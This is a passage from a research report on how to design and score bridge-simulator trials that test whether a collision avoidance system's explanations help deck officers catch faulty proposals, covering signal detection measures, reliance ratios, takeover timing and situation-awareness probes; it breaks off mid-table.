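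Studies of air traffic control suggest that surprise matters, though they disagree about how much. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) found that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own way of solving conflicts. But *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by the same team, reports that controllers in the team's earlier research rejected 25% of the matching advice. The controllers believed that software had produced this advice, though it was based on their own previous solutions.

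The same paper describes a useful way to create surprising proposals. In the first week, 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solved the same conflict four times, with dummy scenarios in between. In the third week, software showed each controller either their own solution or a colleague's, which was different but acceptable. This time, matching the controller's own solution had only a small effect. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, which appears to cover the trainees from these sessions, reports that they accepted matching advice more often, but not significantly so. A study of nine people could easily miss a moderate effect.

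Inviting deck officers twice would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use the pilot sessions that help the team choose foils to also find a safe manoeuvre that few of the officers taking part would have chosen, and have the system propose it. Slowing down is a good candidate because it may be the best option in a narrow channel, but navigators rarely do it to avoid a collision, as one of Jose and colleagues' officers noted.

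### How often the system should be wrong

A real collision avoidance system should rarely make a dangerous proposal. If one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, a trial in which 40 officers each judge eight encounters would probably contain no faults, because the expected number is 0.32. Making three of each officer's eight proposals faulty yields 120 judgements of faulty proposals, but officers will soon learn to distrust the system and will check its proposals far more carefully than they would at sea.

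Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, used that higher rate in an early experiment of this kind. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, each at a different level of transparency. The agent was wrong in three missions per block because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response times did not.

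Keeping the fault rate the same in every block was a good choice, since otherwise participants might have trusted one version more because it made fewer mistakes. But each participant encountered nine faults in 24 missions, and no shipowner would install a system that failed that often. The errors also all came from information outside the agent's plan, so they were more like failing to detect a vessel than weighting an objective badly. The experiment shows that transparency can help people who have good reason to be on guard, but it is weaker evidence about supervisors who have seen hundreds of good proposals in a row.

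This limitation is serious for explanations because their main danger is that they make people too trusting. If frequent faults keep every officer suspicious in the simulator, a persuasive explanation does little harm there, even though it could do serious harm at sea.

Adding short, routine encounters with sound proposals lowers the fault rate with little extra time. If an officer judges eight full encounters, three of them with faulty proposals, adding 24 two-minute encounters lowers the fault rate from 37.5% to about 9% and lengthens the session by 48 minutes. Nine per cent is still far above any realistic rate, but an officer can go through most of the session without meeting a fault.

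The team can also analyse each officer's first faulty proposal separately, because it is the only one the officer sees before catching the system in a mistake. Forty officers provide only 40 such judgements. But if contrastive text helps officers catch later faults and makes them more likely to miss the first, the overall average would hide a serious problem.

The first fault shouldn't come too early. In group interviews, Aylward and colleagues' navigators strongly criticised AIM if it disagreed with their plan near the start of a scenario. They quickly dismissed it as not useful, and even called it potentially dangerous. If its early suggestions matched their plans, they seemed more tolerant of later disagreements. Nobody measured this effect, but it is a good reason to begin with several sound proposals and to place the first fault at the same point in the session for every explanation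 type.

The briefing also affects suspicion. Westin and colleagues told their controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. This was reasonable in a study of preferences, but in a safety trial it would give officers a reason to stop checking. Experimenters should tell officers in every condition, in the same words, that the system can make dangerous mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

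### When there is no answer key

Scoring a decision requires a right answer, but many encounters at sea have more than one. The COLREGs require officers to act with regard to good seamanship, which Aylward and colleagues call "a floating abstract norm". They report that seafarers all know what seamanship is but define it differently. Most descriptions included a good overview of the situation and of how one's own actions affect other vessels. The navigators all agreed that AIM lacked seamanship. A proposal can therefore comply with every rule encoded in the planner and still strike a competent officer as bad seamanship.

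In Trial 3 of Jose and colleagues' study, three of the four officers wanted to call the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. Scoring by the rules would count these officers as wrong, but they might have seen a real weakness in the proposal.

The usual solution is to ask experts, but experts are not fully reliable either. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* notes that instructors assess simulator training subjectively and that research suggests limits to their reliability. A panel of experts needs both consistency and consensus, which Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) distinguish in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*. Consistency is whether a controller solves the same conflict in the same way each time, and consensus is whether different controllers solve it alike.

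A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Recruit at least five experienced officers who will not take part in the trial and did not help design the system. They should come from several companies and training schools, so that the answer key doesn't simply reflect local habits.
2. Show them each encounter as it really is, including any vessel the system has missed, and let them replay it. Leave out the explanations, which might persuade the panel as easily as the participants.
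3. Have each expert rate the proposal alone as acceptable or unacceptable, give a reason, and mark the latest moment at which a takeover would still help.
4. Ask whether an officer could have discovered the fault with the equipment in the simulator. If no one could, replace the encounter.
5. Repeat a few encounters in disguised form to check whether the experts agree with themselves.
6. Before the trial starts, classify each proposal as acceptable, unacceptable or disputed, according to a rule fixed in advance.

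If the rule requires at least four of five experts to agree, 37.5% of proposals would count as settled even if every expert tossed a coin. Requiring all five to agree reduces this to about 6%, but then one expert with unusual views can make any proposal count as disputed.

Whichever rule the team chooses, it should report how well the experts agreed. The raw percentage can look better than it is, because experts who rate most proposals as acceptable will often agree by chance. A common correction is the kappa statistic,

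$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of experts and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose pairs agree on 85% of proposals, and 80% of all ratings are "acceptable". Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.85 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.53. The experts have achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance, which is a much less comfortable result than 85%.

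The Norwegian method excludes any scenario on which its experts disagree. This leaves only scenarios with an agreed answer, but removes the encounters in which officers would most want to know the system's reasons. Keeping some disputed proposals and analysing them separately is better. Nobody can mark those decisions right or wrong, but researchers can still see whether an explanation changes them. If officers approve 50% of disputed proposals with the trajectory display and 80% with contrastive text, the text is much more persuasive than the display on proposals that divided the experts.

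Officers' reasons are worth recording for the settled cases too. An officer may decline an acceptable proposal because they misread the display or because they want to call the other ship first. If many officers give the second reason, the team may need to add a radio to the simulator, or a button that asks the system to wait, before it can fairly count their refusals as errors.

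## Measuring whether the supervisor decides well

With an answer key in place, the team can score what each officer does. Scoring by whether the ship came through safely would mostly measure the collision avoidance system. If one proposal in 100 is faulty, an officer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. Even after approving the faulty proposal, the ship may still come through safely because the vessel that the system missed moves away. Good supervision is also hard to detect, because an officer who checks the radar carefully before approving a sound turn leaves the same record as one who approves it without looking.

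### Separating the decision from the outcome

In the encounter where the system proposes a starboard turn without having detected a fishing boat, one officer makes the bad decision to approve the turn, but the boat happens to move off and the ship passes it safely at 0.8 nautical miles. Another officer rightly declines the turn, takes over and steers clear of the boat, but then handles the ship badly and comes within 0.2 nautical miles of a ferry.

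A trial should therefore record separately whether the officer approved or declined, what the officer did after taking over, and how close the ship came to any other vessel. That distance depends on both the officer and the system.

Researchers can also use a simulator to measure how much the officer contributed. After the session, they rerun the encounter and let the system carry out its proposal without intervention. Suppose the ship would have passed the fishing boat at 0.1 nautical miles, and an officer who took over kept 0.7 miles from every vessel. The intervention gained 0.6 miles. If the system's proposal was sound and would have kept the ship 0.6 miles from other vessels, but the officer who took over kept only 0.4, the intervention lost 0.2 miles. The rerun is exact only if the other ships follow a script. If a member of the research team steered them in response to radio calls,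 the researchers have to guess how those ships would have moved without the intervention.

Officers can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. An officer may decline the turn because 12 degrees seems too small, then turn 30 degrees towards the boat they haven't noticed. Declining counts as correct, so the team needs the officer's stated reason and next manoeuvre to see that the officer missed the fault.

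The team also has to decide beforehand how to score an officer who doesn't respond. If the system starts its manoeuvre unless someone stops it, an officer who does nothing has in effect approved it. If the system waits for permission, an officer who does nothing delays the manoeuvre while the ships get closer.

### Hits and false alarms

Jose and colleagues give the supervisor two options, to approve the manoeuvre or take over. With two kinds of proposal, sound and faulty, this makes four possible results:

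| | Faulty proposal | Sound proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Officer declines | Hit | False alarm |
| Officer approves | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of faulty proposals that officers decline, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that they decline. Both are needed to judge how well an officer decides, since an officer who declines everything has a hit rate of 100%.

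Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every proposal gives the officer some degree of doubt, and that faulty proposals cause more doubt on average than sound ones. The officer declines whenever the doubt exceeds a personal threshold. An explanation can therefore change the results by making faulty proposals easier to distinguish from sound ones or by moving the threshold.

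The first effect is called sensitivity, and its measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 10% becomes −1.28. An officer who declines faulty and sound proposals equally often has a d′ of 0. The position of the threshold, called bias, has its own measure:

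$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A positive $c$ means officers are reluctant to decline, and a negative $c$ means they decline readily. Two invented conditions show why the distinction matters.

| | Trajectory display | Contrastive text added |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 36% |
| d′ | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | 0.84 − (−0.36) = 1.20 |
| c | 0.64 | −0.24 |

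Officers with the text catch far more faults because they decline proposals more readily. They are no better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, since d′ is slightly lower with the text. Reporting only hits would therefore make the text look like a success. The company could probably have got much the same result, with no installation cost, by telling officers to decline whenever they were in any doubt.

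The percentage of correct decisions cannot replace d′, because it depends on the proportion of proposals that are faulty. With equal numbers of faulty and sound proposals, officers are right 70% of the time with the display and 72% with the text. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals at sea are faulty and officers behave the same way, those using the display catch five faults and decline 99 sound proposals, so 89.6% of their decisions are correct. Those using the text catch eight faults but decline 356 sound proposals, so only 64.2% are correct.

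Some companies might still prefer the second condition, which had three more dangerous manoeuvres avoided but 257 more unnecessary takeovers. That could be worthwhile if unnecessary takeovers were harmless, but they aren't always. In the Norwegian bridge-simulator trials described earlier, two of five unnecessary takeovers in one scenario led to a close encounter with another ship. The choice depends on how serious each kind of error is, and a trial can inform it only by reporting both rates.

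### Calculating d′ from a few decisions

An officer who judges eight proposals, three of them faulty, will often catch all three faults or decline none of the five sound proposals. The formula then fails, because $z$ is infinite for proportions of 0 and 1. A common correction replaces 0 with $0.5/n$ and 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of faulty proposals for one rate and sound proposals for the other. A perfect officer is then scored as declining 83% of faulty proposals and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.25. With 25 faulty and 75 sound proposals, the same correction gives a perfect officer a d′ of about 4.5. Researchers can therefore compare corrected scores only between conditions with the same numbers of faulty and sound proposals.

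Pooling everyone's decisions before calculating d′ avoids the infinities but can understate d′ when officers have different thresholds. Suppose one officer has 50% hits and 10% false alarms, and another has 90% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 1.28, with different thresholds, but their pooled rates of 70% and 30% give a d′ of only 1.05. If an explanation made officers' thresholds more alike, the pooled figure would rise even though nobody had become better at spotting faults. A statistical model that estimates a threshold for each officer deals with this better than either shortcut.

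The theory also assumes that the supervisor's doubt varies about as much for faulty proposals as for sound ones. That may be wrong on a ship, where some faults are obvious and others are very hard to notice, so trials should report separate rates for each type of fault alongside d′.

### When sensitivity rises but people catch no more faults

An experiment with far more decisions than a ship trial could include shows how these measures can diverge. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software agent recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Each student did half the missions with a basic display and half with a display that showed how the agent had scored the vehicles and the factors it had used.

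The fuller display raised d′ and made students more inclined to agree with the agent. They accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected no more of its incorrect ones. In an invented ship example with the same pattern, the hit rate stays at 50% while the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%. This raises d′ from 0.84 to 1.28 and spares the crew many needless takeovers, but just as many dangerous manoeuvres go ahead.

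(The experiment uses "hit" for accepting correct advice, the reverse of the convention here. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing studies need to check which convention each one follows.)

Half the students also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its incorrect and its correct advice, with no significant change in sensitivity. This is the same kind of shift as in the two invented conditions above. The students used the confidence label to decide when to be more suspicious, but it didn't help them find out what was wrong.

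In 10% of the missions where the agent's recommendation was right, its display still contained an error that made no difference to the answer. This would be worth copying in a maritime trial, because without such errors students could have rejected the recommendation whenever they saw any mistake. On a ship, the system might label a vessel several miles astern as the wrong type. An officer who declined a sound turn because of that label would have noticed the error but misjudged its importance.

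The agent's reliability also affects how much transparency helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, studied two problems: people tend to reject good advice from unreliable automation and accept bad advice from reliable automation. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants learned before each block of trials how reliable the automation would be. Greater transparency reduced the first problem, and in the low-reliability blocks it also helped people reject incorrect advice. It did not reduce the second problem, and Gegoff and colleagues suggested that people may not have examined the extra information closely enough when they expected the automation to be right.

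The high-reliability blocks are more relevant to ships, which is another reason to include the short routine encounters recommended earlier. Comparing hit rates early and late in a long run of sound proposals would also show whether an explanation still helps once officers have stopped expecting faults.

### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Hits and false alarms show what officers decided, but not whether the system changed their minds. An officer who approves a faulty turn may have abandoned a correct judgement, or may have wanted to make the same turn anyway. Researchers can separate these cases by asking for a judgement before and after the advice appears.

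Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two ratios for this purpose. The first, relative AI reliance, is about people who start out wrong and receive correct advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which they change to the right answer}}{\text{all cases in which they were wrong and the advice was right}}$$

The second, relative self-reliance, is about people who start out right and receive wrong advice:

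$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which they keep the right answer}}{\text{all cases in which they were right and the advice was wrong}}$$

A person who always follows advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who relies on the advice exactly when it is right scores 1 on both. The ratios leave out cases where the person already agrees with the advice, because these don't clearly show whether the person is relying on the system (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

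Explanations tend to help more with the first ratio than with the second. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a 200-participant experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected how often people adopted correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations listing the important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who had no explanation.

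An overall score can hide this asymmetry. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When most of the advice is right, an explanation that only makes people more compliant still raises the score.

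The ratios are harder to use on a ship than in these experiments. An officer who has seen no proposal can't approve or decline one, so the officer's first judgement has to be a manoeuvre. If the officer would turn 30 degrees to starboard and the system proposes 12 degrees, both may be acceptable, and it isn't clear that they disagree. The team would need its experts to rate the officer's own manoeuvre as well as the system's.

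Each officer would also provide very little data. Suppose officers would judge 80% of encounters correctly by themselves, and each sees three faulty proposals and five sound ones. On average, an officer would provide 2.4 cases for the second ratio and only one for the first. Many officers would provide no cases for the first ratio, so researchers couldn't calculate it for them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that research on the measures' validity across domains is still limited.

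### Asking first changes the job

The more serious objection is that asking for a first judgement changes the supervisor's task. To state a manoeuvre before seeing the proposal, an officer must study the radar, work out which ships matter and form a plan. A supervisor at sea might do none of this until the alert arrives, and might then look only at the system's track. Asking for a judgement first gets the officer involved in the decision again, which is what the explanations are supposed to help with.

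Stating a plan may also make people reluctant to abandon it. Having to think before receiving advice is a known remedy for over-reliance, called a cognitive forcing function. If supervisors must state a plan before seeing the advice, every group receives this remedy, including the one with only a trajectory display. This may make all the explanations look safer than they are and shrink the differences between them.

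As a compromise, the team can run the main encounters without asking for a first judgement and score them by hits and false alarms, which don't require one. It can then ask for first judgements in a few extra encounters at the end, when asking can no longer influence the main results. Alternatively, the pilot officers who help to choose foils can judge the same encounters unaided. Their answers show how often officers would have been right without the system, but not which participants changed their minds.

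### Explanations in a dashboard and in conversation

The largest relevant comparison of dashboards and conversation used the two-stage method on a non-maritime task. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people online to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each applicant was described by eleven features, such as income and credit history. Participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was right in 70% of cases.

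One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the factors that mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, and one of these groups was also steered towards the features they had said were important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4, a now-old language model.

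| | Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Language-model chatbot | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. People using the language-model chatbot were also significantly worse at this than people using the dashboard. Accuracy differed little between groups, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.059), so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the main result. Every group's accuracy was below 0.70, the score they would have got by accepting all the advice.

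The published averages allow a further calculation that connects this study with signal detection. Let $a$ be the share of right advice that people accepted and $b$ the share of wrong advice. Because each decision was a choice between two answers, and 70% of the advice was right,

$$\text{agreement} = 0.7a + 0.3b \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7a + 0.3(1-b)$$

With the language model, people agreed with the advice in 89% of cases and were accurate in 63%. Solving the equations gives $a = 0.87$ and $b = 0.93$, so they declined about 7% of the wrong advice and 13% of the right advice. People who saw only the advice declined about 30% of the wrong advice and 24% of the right advice, and people with the dashboard declined about 15% and 14%. Rounding could move these estimates by up to two points. On these figures, no group was much good at telling right advice from wrong, and the explanations mainly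 made people decline less of both.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The language-model group was the worst at naming the features that most influenced the AI model, even though it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with the dashboard group's 34. Fluent answers may have made the advice seem better founded than it was.

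Deck officers might resist wrong advice better than the participants in the loan study did. Those participants had only eleven features of each applicant to judge from, and over three-quarters of them had no background in machine learning. An officer who doubts a turn can check the radar or look out of the window. But the officer may have little time to check when other ships are closing in, and the loan study didn't test that kind of time pressure.

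Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, made a similar comparison that is closer to safety work. Software flagged possible cyberattacks on a drone network, and 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning checked its verdicts. One third were given no explanation, one third saw explanations on a dashboard, and one third used a chatbot with access to the same explanations. Each person judged 20 alerts, and the software was wrong about six of them.

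Reported accuracy was 0.62 without explanation, 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with conversation. Accepting every verdict would have scored 0.70, so the dashboard's advantage over not checking was less than one alert per person. Resistance to wrong advice was 0.57 without explanation, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with conversation.

These results can't count as independent support for the loan study, because most of the numbers are the same. Of the 15 averages that Nguyen and colleagues report for decisions and reliance, 13 match He and colleagues' averages for the advice-only, dashboard and language-model groups to two decimal places. All 15 standard deviations and all five test statistics match too. Only the average accuracy figures for the dashboard and language-model groups differ. Different people doing a different task would hardly produce such a match by chance. The test statistic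 for resistance to wrong advice, 38.26, fits He and colleagues' larger study better than the drone study. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for the larger study's 306 people in five groups, but only about 10 for the drone study's 57 people in three. Until someone explains the match, summaries of the evidence should leave out the drone figures.

Even sound figures from this design would be weak evidence about live supervision, because the participants were checking alerts after the event and were not professional drone operators. A ship trial could usefully copy how the researchers chose the alerts, though. They included some where the software was wrong with high confidence and some where it was right with low confidence, so participants couldn't do well just by following the confidence score. If a collision avoidance system displays its confidence,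 the trial needs faulty proposals made with high confidence, such as a turn towards a boat the system has not detected.

### Time to decide and time to spare

Decision time runs from when the proposal appears until the officer approves or declines it. It is simple to record but easily misread, because a fast decision may be well informed or made without thought.

In the head-on encounter at the start of this report, an officer who spends another 40 seconds on the explanation and then approves the 12-degree turn loses only about 0.03 miles, or some 50 metres, of passing distance. If the officer uses those 40 seconds to conclude that the turn is too small, and turns 30 degrees instead, the passing distance rises from 0.6 to about 1.5 miles, which is far better than approving the smaller turn quickly. In an encounter that allows only 60 seconds, however, the same 40 seconds would use up most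 of the time available.

Safety therefore depends on how much time was left when the officer took over. The experts who judged the encounters marked the latest moment at which a takeover would still help. The takeover margin is the time between the officer's takeover and that moment. If that moment falls six minutes before the closest approach and the officer takes over eight minutes before the closest approach, the margin is two minutes. A 20-second difference between explanation types hardly matters when the margin is two minutes, but it may decide the outcome when the margin is 15 seconds.

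Decision times are most informative when the team reports them separately for sound and faulty proposals, and for right and wrong decisions. Ideally, an explanation would help officers approve sound proposals sooner without rushing their review of faulty ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people decided faster with the fuller display, but it included only correct decisions, so it doesn't show whether they also accepted bad advice faster.

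Average takeover times can also mislead, because officers who never take over have no time to include. Suppose ten officers in each group face the same faulty proposal. With the trajectory display, four take over, after 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds. With contrastive text, four take over at the same times, and four more after 70, 80, 90 and 100 seconds. On these figures, the text has led four more officers to act and delayed nobody, yet the average takeover time is 65 seconds with the text and 45 with the display. Plotting the share of officers who have taken over by each second avoids this problem.

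How smoothly people take over also matters. *When more is less* measured this in an experiment with 48 people in cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. The transparency of the car's software agent affected takeover time, how well people kept in lane, and how abruptly the car's acceleration changed. People also took longer to take over when the agent was more reliable. The maritime equivalent of a rough takeover is a series of small course changes, which the COLREGs tell officers to avoid. Researchers can count these from the simulator's record.

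### Passing distance

The distance at the closest point of approach is the most direct measure of safety, but it depends on the system as well as the officer. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested a highly reliable but imperfect decision aid in a simple simulated collision avoidance task. Some of the aid's recommendations came with a confidence level that reflected the difficulty of the situation. People who followed the aid passed other ships at a greater distance. Showing its confidence did not make people follow it more often overall or make their manoeuvres safer.

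The first finding is expected from a good aid and doesn't show that people knew when to follow it. An explanation that persuaded everyone to obey would probably also have increased the average passing distance, because most of the advice was sound and the rare bad recommendations would have had little effect on the average. A ship trial should therefore compare passing distances separately for encounters where the aid gives bad advice.

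*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports a later experiment in which a different kind of information had more effect. Telling people beforehand which features of a situation the aid used made them follow it more and perform better. This suggests that what people learn about a system before an encounter may matter as much as what it displays during one, and a trial that trains its groups differently could confound the two effects. However, the finding concerns compliance with an aid that was usually right.

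Passing distance can also be the wrong goal. Scoring officers on distance alone would reward those who made a large detour to avoid a ship that was never a danger. In one experiment in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), the aid always recommended the turn that gave the greatest separation from the other ship, so people who followed it would pass farther away almost by definition. In a second experiment, the aid also considered efficiency and procedure, so its best recommendation may not have been the turn that left the most room. The planner that Jose and colleagues use similarly weighs several criteria.

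It is better to set a minimum safe distance for each encounter and count how often officers go below it than to average the passing distances, because an average can hide near-collisions. Passes at 0.7 and 0.9 miles have the same average as passes at 0.1 and 1.5 miles, but the pass at 0.1 miles was nearly a collision. The measure has to cover every vessel nearby, because an officer may clear the ship ahead by turning towards another.

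### A second task

A supervisor who oversees several ships or has to answer a radio needs some spare attention. Researchers can measure spare attention by adding a second task and seeing how well people do it while they supervise.

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while watching a small robot cross a large map. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as water. Half learned beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. The researchers treated time spent on the game as a sign of trust, because people who trust a robot feel free to ignore it.

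On the first two maps, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often than those without it. By the third map, the difference had disappeared. Everyone reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, with or without an explanation. The pattern was statistically significant overall, but comparisons on individual maps were not. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the difference may have disappeared partly because of the third map's design.

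A better score on the second task is an improvement only if supervision doesn't suffer. Supervision didn't suffer in this experiment, but a robot rolling into water is much easier to notice than a boat missing from a list of detected vessels. Suppose officers with contrastive text answer 18 of 20 radio calls, and those with only the trajectory display answer 15. If both groups decline 60% of the faulty proposals, with similar false alarm rates, the text has probably freed some of the officers' attention. If the text group declines only 45%, its officers may have answered more calls because they stopped checking the system.

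The second task should come from the job, such as answering radio calls, making log entries or handling alerts from another ship. These tasks compete with the explanations for the officer's eyes, ears and hands as they would at work, whereas a video game might put a chat window at a disadvantage simply because both need a keyboard. Every group also needs the same instruction about which task takes priority. Otherwise some officers will ignore the radio to watch the traffic while others neglect the traffic to answer the radio, and these differences will look like effects of the explanations.

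## Measuring awareness, workload, trust and preference

A record of approvals and refusals shows what officers decided, but often not why. Suppose officers decline 60% of faulty proposals with a trajectory display, and still 60% when contrastive text is added. They may have learned nothing from the text, or they may have learned something useful but had too little time left to act on it after reading. A designer should remove the text in the first case but only shorten it in the second. To find out which happened, researchers can also measure what officers knew, how hard they worked, how much they trusted the system and what they thought of the explanation. All of these measures can unintentionally favour one explanation type.

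### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an officer knows at a particular moment. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning and blanks the screens. The officer answers questions from memory, and the researchers check the answers against the simulator's record.

The questions cover the three levels of situation awareness. Officers might have to place the nearby vessels on a blank chart (level 1), say which of them must give way (level 2), and estimate how close their ship will pass to each (level 3). Some questions should also be about the planner's information, such as which vessels it has detected. SAGAT can reveal when officers feel well informed but aren't, a problem they could not report themselves.

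Researchers should report answers about the fault separately, because an average score can hide a failure to notice it. An officer may answer nine out of ten questions correctly and miss only the one about the fishing boat that the system failed to detect.

The choice of questions can also determine which explanation type scores best, because some answers are already on the screen. In the table below, every officer has the trajectory display, and some also have contrastive text or a chat window.

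| Question | Who has already seen the answer |
|---|---|
| How close will own ship pass to the ship ahead? | Officers with contrastive text that gives the distance |
| Which rule would a port turn breach? | Officers with contrastive text that cites the rule |
| Which vessels has the system detected? | Everyone, if the display marks them; otherwise only officers who asked the chat software |
| Would the turn still be safe if the ferry headed into port? | Only officers who asked the chat software that question |

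Suppose the contrastive text contains the answers to half the questions. Officers with the text get 90% of those questions right and 55% of the rest, while officers with only the display get 50% and 55%. The overall scores are 72.5% and 52.5%, and the whole difference comes from questions that the text had already answered. An explanation that gives the passing distance is useful, but the result shows only that officers remember what they have just read, not that they understand the encounter better. Researchers should label each question with the conditions that reveal its answer and report scores for the two groups of questions separately.

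Freezing the simulator can also put conversation at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, three typed questions and their answers took 81 seconds, so a freeze at a random moment in a three-minute encounter has a 45% chance of interrupting an exchange. The officer then gets a low score for not knowing something the software was about to explain. Officers with a chat window may also make less effort to memorise answers because they can scroll back to them. That works at sea, but not during a freeze, when the screen is blank.

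One solution is to freeze the simulation just after the officer approves or declines the proposal. The dialogue is usually over by then, and the officer's knowledge at the moment of decision matters most. But a freeze gives officers a rest, and they can pick up clues from its questions about what to look for, so the team should leave the main encounters uninterrupted and use SAGAT in a few extra ones.

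### Asking questions during the run

Researchers can instead ask questions while the simulation continues and the screens stay on. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the operator first signals that they are ready for a question. The delay before this signal roughly measures workload, and the time they take to answer correctly measures awareness. On a ship's bridge, the question can come as a radio call from another vessel about which side the operator's ship will pass on.

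Officers get credit on these live probes for knowing where to find a fact, even if they haven't memorised it. The probes cannot distinguish an officer who already knew the answer from one who found it quickly. Answering them also takes officers' attention away from the traffic, and a question about the starboard side may lead an officer to notice the fishing boat there.

The channel used for a probe matters too, because a spoken probe competes with a spoken explanation, and a typed one competes with the chat window for the keyboard. An officer with a chat window may also pass the question on to the software. This is reasonable for a supervisor, but the response time then partly measures the software's speed, so the team should record when officers do this.

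### Awareness with and without reasons

The experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues with 34 navigators is the most direct maritime evidence on whether showing a system's reasoning improves awareness. It used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Its four levels of transparency varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and lengthened comprehension times at every level of transparency. However, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness, so navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in complex traffic.

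In this experiment, reasons helped navigators understand more but also made them take longer, which supports both sides of the disagreement about whether reasons help most in difficult encounters or take too much attention there. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in applying the principle where time is critical. As in the SAGAT example above, some of the gain at level 2 may arise because questions about the system's reasoning are easier for people who have it on the screen. The navigators' task was to interpret what the system was doing, so the result does not show that they would have declined more faulty proposals.

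Madsen and colleagues' 2025 ship simulator study of transparency layers, which used SAGAT and also measured user satisfaction, had more mixed results. Participants liked the layers that helped with projection, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made the design look successful, but SAGAT showed that awareness did not improve at every level. Participants also tended to make passive decisions, which SAGAT could not have revealed because an officer can know exactly what the ship will do next and still let it happen. Only a trial with faulty proposals could determine whether that passivity does any harm.

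### Workload

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a run, participants rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they performed, effort and frustration. Many researchers average the six ratings. In the original version, participants first choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight.

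The scoring method can change which explanation looks more demanding, as these invented ratings show.

| | Mental | Physical | Time | Poor performance | Effort | Frustration | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
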